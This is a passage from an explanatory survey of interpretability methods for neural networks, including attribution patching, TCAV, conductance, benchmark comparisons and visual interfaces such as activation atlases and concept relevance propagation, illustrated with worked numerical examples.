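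Grad-CAM usually uses the last convolutional layer, whose channels respond to whole objects and parts. That layer's grid is typically 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 for a 224-by-224-pixel image (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*). Each cell of a 7-by-7 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels, which is too coarse for a dermatologist inspecting the border of a mole. Earlier layers have finer grids, but their maps are noisier. Domeniconi and colleagues multiply maps from early and late layers so that the late ones suppress the noise. Selvaraju and colleagues had instead multiplied the Grad-CAM map by guided backpropagation, which adds sharp detail but brings in that method's faults.

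### Directions chosen by a person

A channel need not correspond to anything a person would name. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) therefore begins with a concept that someone wants to ask about, and the network's designers need not have had it in mind during training. The method is called TCAV, for *testing with concept activation vectors*. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, gives the example of asking whether the concept "woman" affects a classifier's score for "doctor". The procedure is:

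1. Collect some images that show the concept and some that do not.
2. Record one layer's activations for both sets, and train a linear classifier to separate them.
3. Take the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, on the concept's side. This is the concept activation vector v.
4. For each image of a doctor, compute the dot product of v with the gradient of the "doctor" score at that layer.

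If v is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient is (2, −1), the dot product is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step toward "woman" would raise the doctor score. The TCAV score is the share of doctor images for which the dot product is positive.

The method assigns a number to a direction, much as other methods do to a neuron. The number measures sensitivity rather than contribution, because the calculation never multiplies by how strongly the image shows the concept. The score also counts only signs, so a score of 0.9 could come from large effects or from tiny ones that nearly all point the same way. And since a linear classifier will find some direction between almost any two small sets of images, the score means little without a comparison to scores for randomly chosen sets.

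### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline input, to hidden units. The *conductance* of a hidden unit h is the part of the input's attribution that flows through it:

Cond(h) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h)(∂h/∂xᵢ) dα

The two derivatives describe how the output responds to the unit and how the unit responds to the input. Computing this formula directly required custom gradient code and did not scale well. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that it equals an integral over the unit's own activation:

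Cond(h) = ∫ (∂F/∂h) dh

taken along the path that h follows as the input moves from baseline to actual value. One only has to record the unit's activation and gradient at each step, multiply the gradient by the change in activation, and add up.

The one-input network from the previous section, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), has a single hidden unit, h = ReLU(1 − x). As x moves from its baseline of 0 to 2, h falls from 1 to 0. The derivative of f with respect to h is −1, so the conductance is (−1) × (0 − 1) = 1, the full change in the output. At x = 2 the unit's activation is 0, so activation times gradient gives 0, and deleting the unit would not change the output. The output rose because the unit switched off, and conductance includes this effect because it compares the unit's value with its baseline value of 1.

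*Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) applies conductance to a search-ranking model. It explains that a neuron gets no credit for changes along stretches of the path from baseline to input where the output stays flat, even if those changes are large. Shrikumar and colleagues found that DeepLIFT also gave strong results on hidden units and was faster, though it lacks some of conductance's theoretical guarantees.

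### Direct logit attribution

The simplest way to attribute a transformer's output to internal units is *direct logit attribution*, which needs no gradient. A component that writes the vector o to the residual stream directly contributes u · o to a token's logit, where u is the token's vector in the matrix that produces the logits. Using the difference between two tokens' vectors as u gives the component's contribution to the difference between their logits. For example, if a head writes (2, 1), and the vectors are (1, 0) for "Mary" and (0, 1) for "John", the head raises the "Mary" logit by 2 and the "John" logit by 1, a difference of 1 in favor of "Mary". The contributions add up only if the final rescaling of the stream is held fixed at its value on that prompt.

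The method ignores indirect influence, and the final matrix reads the stream only at the last position to make this prediction. The method therefore gives zero to every MLP neuron at an earlier position, although many of these neurons matter. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neuron in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B that contributed most to the next token, counting indirect routes. In the first layer, that neuron was at an earlier position more than half of the time.

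### Activation patching

*Activation patching* measures indirect effects as well. It needs two prompts, for example "City: Barcelona, Country:" and "City: Beijing, Country:".

1. Run the model on both prompts, and save the activations from the Beijing prompt.
2. Run the Barcelona prompt again, but overwrite one unit with its saved Beijing value and let the later layers recompute.
3. Record how much the score for "Spain" changes.

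Write x for the original prompt, x′ for the altered one, n for the unit and s for the score. The effect is

I(n) = s(x, with n set to n(x′)) − s(x)

The model produces the saved value for some prompt, whereas setting a unit to zero may put the network in a state it never otherwise enters. The altered prompt also determines what the experiment measures. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such methods, gives the example of a sentence in which the model must choose the correct name from two. If the altered prompt swaps in a random third name, the experiment measures the model's preference for the correct name over a random one, which is a different task.

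One can also copy a value from the run on the original prompt into the run on the altered one, and the two directions can give different results. Suppose the score is the larger of two units' values, and both units are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one. Setting either unit to 0 in the original run changes nothing, because the other still supplies the 1, but setting either to 1 in the altered run restores the whole score. If the score is instead the smaller of the two values, the first patch removes the whole score and the second changes nothing. So a report that a unit "had no effect" is incomplete unless it gives the direction of the patch.

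Patching every unit this way is rarely practical. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt.

### Attribution patching

*Attribution patching*, which the researcher Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all of these effects at once:

Î(n) = (n(x′) − n(x)) · ∂s/∂n, with the gradient taken on the original prompt

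This is activation times gradient, except that the reference is the unit's activation on the altered prompt instead of zero, and the sign is reversed so that the result estimates the change the patch would cause. If a unit's activation goes from 4 to 1 and its gradient is 0.5, the estimate is (1 − 4) × 0.5 = −1.5. One forward pass on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass gives all the gradients.

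Kramár and colleagues rank the units by estimated effect, then measure the top ones exactly. The exact measurement corrects estimates that are too high, but a unit whose estimate is far too low never ranks high enough to be measured. They traced such misses to two causes.

Gradient estimates of attribution can be far too small when attention is saturated. An attention head compares a *query* from the reading position with a *key* from each position it can read, and a softmax turns the match scores into attention weights. When only one key varies, its weight follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. At a match score of 6, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is 0.0025. If the altered prompt's key would lower the match score to −2, the weight would fall by 0.88, but the gradient estimate of the fall is 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02, about 45 times too small.

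The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a unit raises the score by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through a later layer, so its true effect is 1. A 10% error in the indirect part turns −9 into −9.9, and the estimated total drops to 0.1.

### Repairs

Kramár and colleagues' improved version, AtP*, treats the two problems separately. For queries and keys, it recomputes the attention weights exactly with the swapped value and uses the gradient only for the steps after that. For all queries and keys together, this takes less computation than two more forward passes.

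To handle cancellation, AtP* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. If the model in the example has ten layers and one later layer carries the whole indirect effect, blocking that layer gives 10, blocking the unit's own layer gives 0, and the other eight passes give 0.1 each. The sum is 10.8, which is divided by nine (one less than the number of layers, to make up for the zero) to give 1.2. This estimate loses the sign of the effect but is close to its true size of 1.

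Kramár and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters by counting the forward passes needed to find and confirm the most influential units. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, including patching units in groups, and AtP* found some important units that the plain version missed. The additional backward passes are not always worth the extra compute, because cancellation depends heavily on the prompt and averaging over many prompts already reduces the problem.

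Variants based on Integrated Gradients take the gradient at several points between the two prompts. In the attention example, splitting the move from 6 to −2 into five equal steps and using the slope at the middle of each gives an estimated fall of 0.89, against a true fall of 0.88. Mueller and colleagues tested two versions. One moves the input's token vectors from one prompt to the other and recomputes the whole network at each step, which takes five passes for five steps. The other moves the activations of one layer at a time, so the number of passes also grows with the number of layers.

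*Relevance patching* (RelP) keeps the cost at two forward passes and one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient in the formula with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation:

Î(n) = (n(x′) − n(x)) · ρ(n)

Computing ρ requires a backward pass that holds certain quantities constant. One is the divisor in the normalization step, which divides the residual stream by its own size. Because of this step, doubling the stream just before the final matrix leaves the logits unchanged, so with a reference of zero, activation times gradient summed over the whole stream is about zero. Holding the divisor constant prevents this. When the network multiplies two input-dependent quantities outside the attention heads, RelP splits the credit equally between them.

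Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates from attribution patching and RelP with exact activation patching across 100 pairs of prompts. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP's advantage was smaller for attention outputs. A high correlation shows only that the estimates are proportional to the true effects, so their sizes could still be wrong.

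RelP holds the attention weights constant, which avoids the attention problem without solving it. As in relevance propagation to the input, the key that moved the attention weight by 0.88 would get no credit.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* keeps the formula unchanged and estimates its error. On a single prompt, the errors of many units have the same sign, so the method measures a small, varied sample of units exactly and adds their median error to the estimates for the unmeasured units. On MLP neurons of Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same computing time exactly measuring the units with the largest estimates. Errors also recur from prompt to prompt. For attention heads on factual questions, corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79%. Both gains depend on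 a representative sample, and the second also requires many prompts for the same task.

### How the methods compare

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods on equal terms. Its first track asks each method to find a *circuit*, a part of the network that performs a task on its own. Most methods score the *edges*, the connections between units, and some score the units themselves. The benchmark keeps the highest-scoring fraction, replaces everything else with values from an altered prompt, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer survives:

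f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the difference in logits between the right answer and the answer to the altered prompt, C is the circuit, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with everything replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit has the same logit difference as the full model. The benchmark computes this value for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The *circuit-model distance* is the area between the resulting curve and 1, so 0 is best.

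The four tasks are arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions, school science questions, and *indirect object identification* (IOI), in which the model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, though not every model was tested on every task. Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to contain a known circuit. For that model, the table shows a score that is 1 when a method ranks every true edge above every false one and about 0.5 for guessing. The other columns show circuit-model distance, and the mean is taken over all 11 combinations of model and task.

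| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen | Mean of 11 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Activation patching, edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run on all | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients over inputs, edges | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients over activations, edges | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
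| Attribution patching, units | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Integrated Gradients, units | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.62 |

Mueller and colleagues name Integrated Gradients over inputs as the best method on average. On this measure, its lead over plain attribution patching is small. Its lead is much larger on the benchmark's other measure, the area under the curve, which gives higher scores to circuits that do the task well, even if they outperform the full model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores on hidden test data of 1.56 for Integrated Gradients over inputs and 0.93 for attribution patching. So the extra passes seem to matter most for finding the units that help the model.

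Activation patching, the exact method, did badly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be partly because it runs slowly, which forced them to use fewer examples. A deeper reason is that it measures the effect of each edge alone, while the benchmark replaces many edges together, and the separate effects may not add up to the combined effect. Units also scored poorly partly because the benchmark counts keeping one unit as keeping all of its outgoing edges.

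Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits in Arad and colleagues' shared task, an open competition on the same benchmark. The best entry by area under the curve averaged the scores of four existing methods. It reached 2.43 on IOI with GPT-2, compared with 1.85 for Integrated Gradients over inputs, but its team ran it on only three of the 11 combinations. Another entry discarded edges whose scores changed sign between samples of the data. It matched or slightly beat the earlier methods on most circuit-model distances, but did worse on multiple-choice questions with Llama, where its distance was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for Integrated Gradients over inputs. Small differences on that test set mean little because it has only 50 questions, but this difference is large.

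Neither set of scores includes AtP* or RelP. The closest evidence on RelP is Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' own comparison with Integrated Gradients on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, using features from sparse autoencoders as units. RelP's circuits recovered about as much of the model's performance as those from Integrated Gradients, which needed ten integration steps. The choice of unit made more difference than the choice of method. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while roughly 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half.

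## How do interfaces for image models combine attribution with activations?

Attribution methods can score every unit in a network, but this produces far more scores than anyone can read, and each unit is identified only by an index. The displays in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* replace the index with a picture of what the unit responds to, and combine units into few enough groups for a person to inspect.

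### Two complaints about pixel heatmaps

Olah and colleagues criticized the usual display, an attribution map over pixels, for two reasons. First, pixels are a poor unit for attribution. A pixel's meaning depends on the pixels around it, its value changes with brightness even when the picture's content stays the same, and it is far removed from a concept like "labrador retriever". Second, the map covers only one class at a time and doesn't show what the network responded to in a bright patch. If the patch lies on a dog's ear, the network may have responded to the ear's shape, color or fur, and the map would look the same in each case.

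These interfaces score hidden units instead of pixels, so the question becomes whether the "floppy ear" detected at a position mattered, rather than whether a pixel's color did. To compare their displays, suppose a photograph shows a labrador and a cat on a lawn, and a small made-up layer has three positions and three channels. Each cell gives activation × gradient = contribution to the "labrador retriever" logit.

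| | Dog's head | Cat | Lawn | Channel total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ears | 4 × 2 = 8 | 0 × 2 = 0 | 0 × 2 = 0 | 8 |
| Fur | 3 × 1 = 3 | 3 × −1 = −3 | 0 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Grass | 0 × 0 = 0 | 0 × 0 = 0 | 8 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Position total | 11 | −3 | 0 | 8 |

The gradient for fur changes sign because later layers combine the fur with whatever is next to it, and fur beside a cat's face lowers the score for "labrador".

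### Semantic dictionaries and activation grids

The basic display is the *semantic dictionary*. It pairs each activation at one position with a feature visualization of its unit and sorts the pairs by activation. To make a feature visualization, a program starts from noise and repeatedly adjusts the image to raise the unit's activation. At the dog's head in the example, the dictionary would show a picture of floppy ears, then one of fur.

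Olah and colleagues preferred pictures to words because words lose detail. GoogLeNet's floppy-ear channels, for example, differ in the ear's droop, length and surroundings, and some things a network might detect, such as the column of glittering light where the sun hits rippling water, have no short name. They preferred optimized images to photographs that activate a unit because a photograph also contains things that merely tend to accompany what the unit detects. This approach assumes that the pictures are reliable, which is a separate question. Olah and colleagues chose GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, so the display may work less well for other networks.

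A semantic dictionary contains no information about the answer, so on the lawn it would put grass at the top.

An *activation grid* extends the idea to the whole photograph, with one picture for each position, made to match the combined response of all the channels there. Grids show edges in early layers and object parts in later ones. But pictures of equal size don't show how strongly the network responded, so Olah and colleagues scaled the area of each cell by the magnitude of its activation vector (the square root of the sum of its squared activations). In the example, the magnitudes are 5 for the dog's head, 3 for the cat and 8 for the lawn. The lawn would have the largest cell, and the cell for the dog's head would blend ears and fur.

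### Spatial attribution

The next display lays attribution over the activation grid. It computes each position's contribution to all 1,000 class logits, then uses dimensionality reduction to reduce these to a few numbers that fit in one overlay. When the reader hovers over a position, a legend lists the classes it contributes to most. The same display might show that the dog's head supports "labrador retriever" and the cat supports "tiger cat".

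Hovering also shows attribution between hidden layers, which is calculated the same way but with an activation in a later layer in place of the logit. For example, a reader can hover over the position where a middle layer detected a floppy ear and see which positions in an earlier layer contributed to that detection. Class activation mapping also scores the positions of a hidden layer, but it draws the scores on the photograph, so it doesn't show what the layer detected at each position.

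Spatial attribution adds up the attributions of all the channels at each position, so the reader can't see how much each channel contributed. For example, if a channel that detects ears contributes 8 at the dog's head and one that detects fur contributes 3, the reader sees only the total of 11.

The raw gradients also needed cleaning up. GoogLeNet uses max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small window, so the whole gradient goes to that one position. Suppose a window contains activations of 5, 4, 1 and 0 and receives a gradient of 10:

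| Activation | Ordinary gradient | Smoothed gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary rule sends the entire gradient to the largest activation in a pooling window. A tiny change that makes another activation the largest therefore moves the entire gradient to it, which makes the map noisy. Olah and colleagues instead divided the gradient in proportion to the activations. They also canceled out a checkerboard pattern, which can arise when pooling windows overlap, because some positions belong to more windows than others and can collect more gradient.

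The smoothed values are no longer gradients of GoogLeNet. Multiplying them by the activations gives 25 + 16 + 1 = 42, whereas the ordinary gradient gives 50. Neither total matches the effect of intervening on a single unit. For example, setting the 5 to zero would lower the window's output only from 5 to 4, so the linear estimate of the effect on the score would be 10. Smoothing makes the display easier to read, but whether it also makes the display more accurate depends on the window.

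Like pooling, convolutions that shrink the grid can add noise to hidden-layer maps. In *Smooth Deep Saliency*, Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) traced checkerboard noise to these convolutions and reduced it in ImageNet classifiers and in models that detect tumors in tissue scans.

### Channel attribution

Adding up the contributions over positions instead gives a score for each channel. The display shows the feature visualizations of the channels that contributed most. Hovering over a channel brings up a heatmap of its activations on the photograph and a list of the classes it supports. Clicking it shows which channels in earlier layers contributed most to it and which later channels it supports most, so a reader can trace the "floppy ear" channel back to simpler detectors and forward to the answer.

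The article's opening figure uses this display to compare two possible classifications of one image. It filters the channels of a single middle layer by their attribution to the two classes, and hovering over a channel shows where it was active. One of the classes is "labrador retriever", so a reader would hope to find evidence such as a floppy-ear channel.

In the example, floppy ears get 8 and fur gets 0. The zero is misleading, because fur counted for the labrador on the dog and against it on the cat. You couldn't see this in the heatmap, since it shows activations, and fur has an activation of 3 on both animals. A heatmap of contributions would show 3 on the dog and −3 on the cat.

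Olah and colleagues acknowledged that summing attribution over channels or positions can miss important information. Attributing to single neurons avoids the sums, but there are tens of thousands of neurons. Even checking every channel that slightly affects the output would take a person hours.

### Groups of neurons

Their answer was to let an algorithm choose the groups. The layer's block of activations becomes a matrix A with a row for each position p and a column for each channel c. *Non-negative matrix factorization* (NMF) approximates it by a sum over a few groups g:

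A(p, c) ≈ Σ_g s(p, g) · w(g, c)

The values s map where the group is active, and the values w give its mixture of channels. Each group gets a feature visualization, a map and an attribution to each class, so a single item can show both a detector and its location, such as "floppy ears on the dog's head". None of the values in s or w may be negative, which suits ReLU networks because their activations are never negative. This constraint makes the approximation less efficient, but Olah and colleagues found that the groups seemed more independent and meaningful with it.

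The factorization doesn't have to approximate the activations. The article suggests gradients or attributions as other targets, and the choice determines which question the groups answer. If the example allows only one group, the best fit by squared error is:

| Fitted to | The group | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Grass on the lawn | What did the network detect? |
| Gradients | Floppy ears, equally at all three positions | What would change the score? |
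| Attributions | The dog's head, with ears and fur in the ratio 8 to 3 | What produced the present score? |

The gradient group includes the lawn because a floppy ear there would raise the score just as much as one on the dog. With more groups, the three sets would overlap, but a person can only read a few groups, so the choice matters. The groups in the article's figures are chosen to fit the activations. They can therefore include something that the network detected strongly but didn't use, even if the attribution shown beside it makes clear that it didn't matter. A detector that is important but responds weakly may get no group, and attribution computed afterward can't recover it.

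The groups in different layers also have to line up so that a reader can follow floppy ears from one layer to the next. To achieve this, Olah and colleagues split each activation among the later layer's groups in proportion to the absolute size of its attribution to each. An activation of 6 with attributions of 2 and −1 to two later groups is split into 4 and 2. They then factorize the enlarged matrix and merge the copies. They weren't confident that this was the best method. Another drawback is that the groups are specific to one image, so a second photograph of a labrador needs a new set.

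### A grammar for the displays

Olah and colleagues describe all these displays with one grammar. An interface is a collection of elements, each with a type of content (such as activations or attribution), a style of presentation (such as feature visualizations or an ordinary chart), a layer that the content comes from, and a way of dividing that layer into parts. Operations such as filtering can change what appears.

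| Display | Content | Presentation | Layer divided into | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic dictionary | Activations | Feature visualizations, sorted | Neurons at one position | Effect on the answer |
| Activation grid | Activations | Feature visualizations, scaled | Positions | Separate channels, effect on the answer |
| Spatial attribution | Attribution | Overlay on the grid | Positions | Which channels contributed |
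| Channel attribution | Attribution | Feature visualizations, filtered | Channels | Where each channel contributed |
| Neuron groups | Activations and attribution | Feature visualizations with maps | Groups from factorization | Whatever the groups fail to reproduce |

The grammar is mainly useful for finding combinations that nobody has built. For instance, a method already existed for estimating which training images most influenced a classification. With training images as another kind of content, an interface could show which of them caused the floppy-ear detectors to fire, or which caused those detectors to count toward "labrador retriever".

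The article calls its interfaces speculative, defends their use of attribution only briefly, and doesn't test whether any of the displays lead people to correct conclusions. The later interfaces are more informative about this because some of them produced predictions that their designers could check.

### Activation atlases

All the displays so far explain one image. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, summarized a million images in one map of a GoogLeNet layer:

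1. Run a million training images through the network and save the activation vector at one random position in each.
2. Arrange the vectors in two dimensions so that similar ones lie close together.
3. Divide the plane into a grid and average the vectors in each cell.
4. Make a feature visualization of each average, and label the cell with the class it supports most.

The label comes from averaging activation times gradient over the vectors in the cell. A labrador's ear and a spaniel's ear could fall into the same cell, and the label would show which class such ears support on average, regardless of what surrounds them. In early layers these averages are small and the labels fairly arbitrary, because a texture on its own has little effect on the class. The calculation is exact in the last layer before the logits, since the rest of the network is linear.

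The reader can also fade out everything except the cells that support a chosen class. For "fireboat", a middle layer then shows windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly, so they are evidence for a fireboat only together with the cranes and water.

Comparing two classes revealed stranger combinations. One cell that favored "scuba diver" over "snorkel" showed a round, shiny, metallic shape that also strongly supported "steam locomotive", apparently because the network used the same detector for air tanks. Another detector seemed to respond both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Carter and colleagues predicted that pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale would make the network classify it as a great white shark. When they tried it, the top class changed to "great white shark", and with a larger baseball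 it changed to "baseball".

Carter and colleagues tested ten patches, each on 1,000 images. The patches changed the model's answer to the class they had predicted in about 2 of every 5 images, and in about half when the researchers could choose the best corner and size. They also compared the patches with random noise to check whether the patches worked only by covering up evidence for the original class. The test is good evidence because they used the atlas to find the patches before anyone knew the patches would work. But it covers only one model and classes that the researchers picked, and they note that not every comparison produces a working patch.

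Each picture in an atlas shows an average, so the structure within each cell is lost, and a poor choice of grid size can hide something important. The layout also depends on the settings of the dimensionality reduction. Similar regions appear in unrelated places in the atlases of two layers, so a reader can't follow a concept such as floppy ears from one atlas to the next.

### Summit

*Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) added connections between layers by drawing a graph for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The nodes are channels, shown as feature visualizations, and the edges connect channels in neighboring layers.

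Summit chooses nodes by taking each channel's highest activation on an image and keeping the strongest channels until they account for 3% of the layer's total. It counts how often each channel is kept across all images of the class. To choose edges, it computes how much each channel in one layer adds to each channel in the next and records the five largest influences on every channel. It then uses PageRank, an algorithm that scores a node by the connections leading to it, to pick the part of the graph to display.

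Hohman and colleagues call the result an *attribution graph*, but it differs from what that term now means for language models. The calculation doesn't use the class logit. A channel appears in the graph because it was strongly active on images of the class and well connected to other active channels, whether or not it raised the logit.

This matters for their best-known example, the tench, a kind of fish. The early layers of its graph contain detectors for fingers, hands and people but none for fish or water, and the first fish detectors appear only in a middle layer. Most of the training images of tench show a person holding the fish. Hohman and colleagues concluded that the network uses people detectors to recognize a tench. That is plausible, but the people detectors would be active on those photographs even if the network didn't use them to recognize the fish. To find out whether it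 does, one would have to measure the detectors' attribution to "tench", or remove the detectors and see whether the network still recognizes the fish. The graph for lionfish, a venomous fish that people rarely hold, contained no people detectors, but one would expect that in either case.

Summit also ran into the grass problem. Five channels, including one that responded to the frame of the image, were strongly active whatever the picture showed, and they appeared important in many classes. Hohman and colleagues removed them by hand and recomputed all the graphs. They suggested starting from layer-wise relevance propagation scores instead of activations, which would solve at least part of the problem.

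### Testing an interface by editing the model

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) instead builds the groups from attributions. It studies a network that plays CoinRun, a video game in which the player must avoid enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. One of the network's outputs, the *value function*, estimates the chance of completing the level, with a small discount for time.

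"Understanding RL Vision" computes Integrated Gradients from a hidden layer to the value function, starting from activations of zero, and applies non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to the results from a few thousand game frames. Because NMF can't handle negative numbers, the paper separates positive and negative attributions and stacks the two parts. The resulting groups of channels are the same for every frame, so a color in the interface keeps its meaning throughout a game.

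When there were only a few groups, grouping by attribution usually picked out more important objects than grouping by activation. Four attribution groups corresponded to buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the player or enemies moving right. The activation groups included walls and the edges of the screen. Feature visualization failed on this network and produced clouds of color, so the interface illustrates each group with patches from real frames.

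The interface exposed specific mistakes. In one frame, the value function rose from 95% to 98% because the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network misidentified the player's own crouching figure as a buzzsaw.

Hilton and colleagues then tested the groups by editing the network. If v is the group's direction in activation space, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

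P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

which removes the part of the activation that lies along v and leaves the rest. When v is close to a single channel, as it was here, this roughly amounts to deleting the next layer's connections from that channel. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each version failed, by cause.

| Model | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
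| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw group removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy group removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each edit mainly caused the failure expected from the group's label. Removing the group labeled as left-moving enemies also raised failures from right-moving enemies, possibly because enemies can turn around. These results are stronger evidence for the labels than a convincing picture, because the edits could easily have shown the labels to be wrong.

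The last row shows that the group was only part of how the network detected buzzsaws. A network that couldn't see buzzsaws at all would fail about 32% of levels because of them, but the edited one failed about 13%, so it must have had other ways to detect them that the interface didn't show. Further edits made the network only about 50% blind to buzzsaws before they damaged its other abilities.

Some attributions were also hard to explain. In one frame, the buzzsaw group had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right next to it. Hilton and colleagues suspected that correlated evidence was the cause. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level, so a network that should raise its estimate by 2% there could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. In the second case, a reader of the display would take the wall as a bad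 sign.

The method also needs a network whose units correspond to recognizable things. When Hilton and colleagues trained the network on 100 levels instead of 100,000, the average share of groups that two researchers judged interpretable fell from 84% to 20%. The judgments were subjective and not fully blind.

### Maps for single channels

Channel attribution in the 2018 article shows where a channel was active but not where it contributed to the class score. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) modified layer-wise relevance propagation to show this in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. *Concept Relevance Propagation* (CRP) sends relevance back from the class score as usual, but at a chosen layer it keeps only the relevance of selected channels and passes that on to the pixels. This gives each channel its own attribution map,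 whose values add up to the channel's contribution. If the relevances in the labrador example matched the contributions, the map for floppy ears would add up to 8 and cover the dog's ears, and the map for fur would be positive on the dog and negative on the cat.

CRP also changes which images are used to illustrate a channel. Achtibat and colleagues pick the dataset images in which the channel had the highest relevance to a class, not the highest activation. Judging by the most activating images, several channels in the image model VGG-16 seemed to respond to white strokes in general, but the most relevant images showed white strokes in written characters, which turned out to be watermarks.

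A watermark had appeared in a photograph of a safe. Setting the 20 most relevant channels in the watermark's region to zero, one after another, showed that the watermark helped the network but didn't determine its answer. One of these channels was also relevant for "whistle", "mop", "screw" and "can opener", whose images contained similar watermarks. But the network also used the channel for a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so deleting it might damage these legitimate uses.

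The clearest case for showing attribution beside activation is a set of four VGG-16 channels that all respond to buttons. Their activation maps on a remote control or a laptop look similar, and someone who saw only those might merge the channels into one group. Their attributions differ:

| Channel | Typical images | Attribution to "remote control" | Attribution to "laptop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 94 | Round buttons and dials | Positive | Negative |
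| 357 | Keyboard keys | Negative | Positive |
| 446 | Round and angular buttons | None | Weakly negative or none |

Channel 446 is highly relevant to a third class, "typewriter keyboard". An NMF fitted to activations might well combine these channels, and their opposite contributions would then cancel.

CRP can also label regions of a photograph. For a northern flicker, an ordinary attribution map highlights the head, as it does for almost any bird. The channel scores showed that the dotted texture, mostly on the body, was the most relevant feature for this prediction.

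Achtibat and colleagues also tested the display on people. They trained one classifier to rely on a black border around the image and another not to, and asked groups of 25 online workers whether the border had affected a prediction. Participants who saw CRP answered correctly in 89.1% of the cases where the border had an effect and 72.6% of the cases where it didn't. The figures were 74.9% and 52.6% for Grad-CAM, and 53.7% and 49.7%, close to guessing, for Integrated Gradients. Participants who saw Integrated Gradients were still the most confident, at about 77%, and those who saw CRP rated their explanations the least clear. The participants knew which flaw to look for, so the study doesn't show that they would have discovered it themselves. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline also assigns no attribution to black pixels, which makes a black border a hard case for it.

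## Do the displayed units mean what their pictures and labels suggest?

An interface can compute every contribution correctly and still mislead, because the reader takes the picture or phrase beside each number to be what the unit detects. Suppose the channel labeled "floppy ears" in the labrador example also responds to brown leather. On a photograph of a labrador beside a leather armchair, the display might show a contribution of 8 for floppy ears when 3 of that 8 came from the armchair. The watermark channels that Achtibat and colleagues found were easy to mislabel in much the same way.

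Displays describe a unit with an image optimized to activate it, the dataset examples that activated it most, or a phrase that a person or a language model wrote after looking at those examples. All of these describe what activates the unit, and usually what activates it most strongly. The photograph or prompt under study rarely activates the unit that strongly, so the reader has to assume that the unit means the same thing at an activation of 4 as at 40.

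### Predicting activations from pictures

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) tested whether the pictures help people predict what activates a unit. Participants saw reference images for a unit in GoogLeNet, some that activated it strongly and some weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. They chose correctly 82% of the time with optimized reference images, against 50% for guessing. With natural photographs as references, they were correct 92% of the time, and were faster and more confident.

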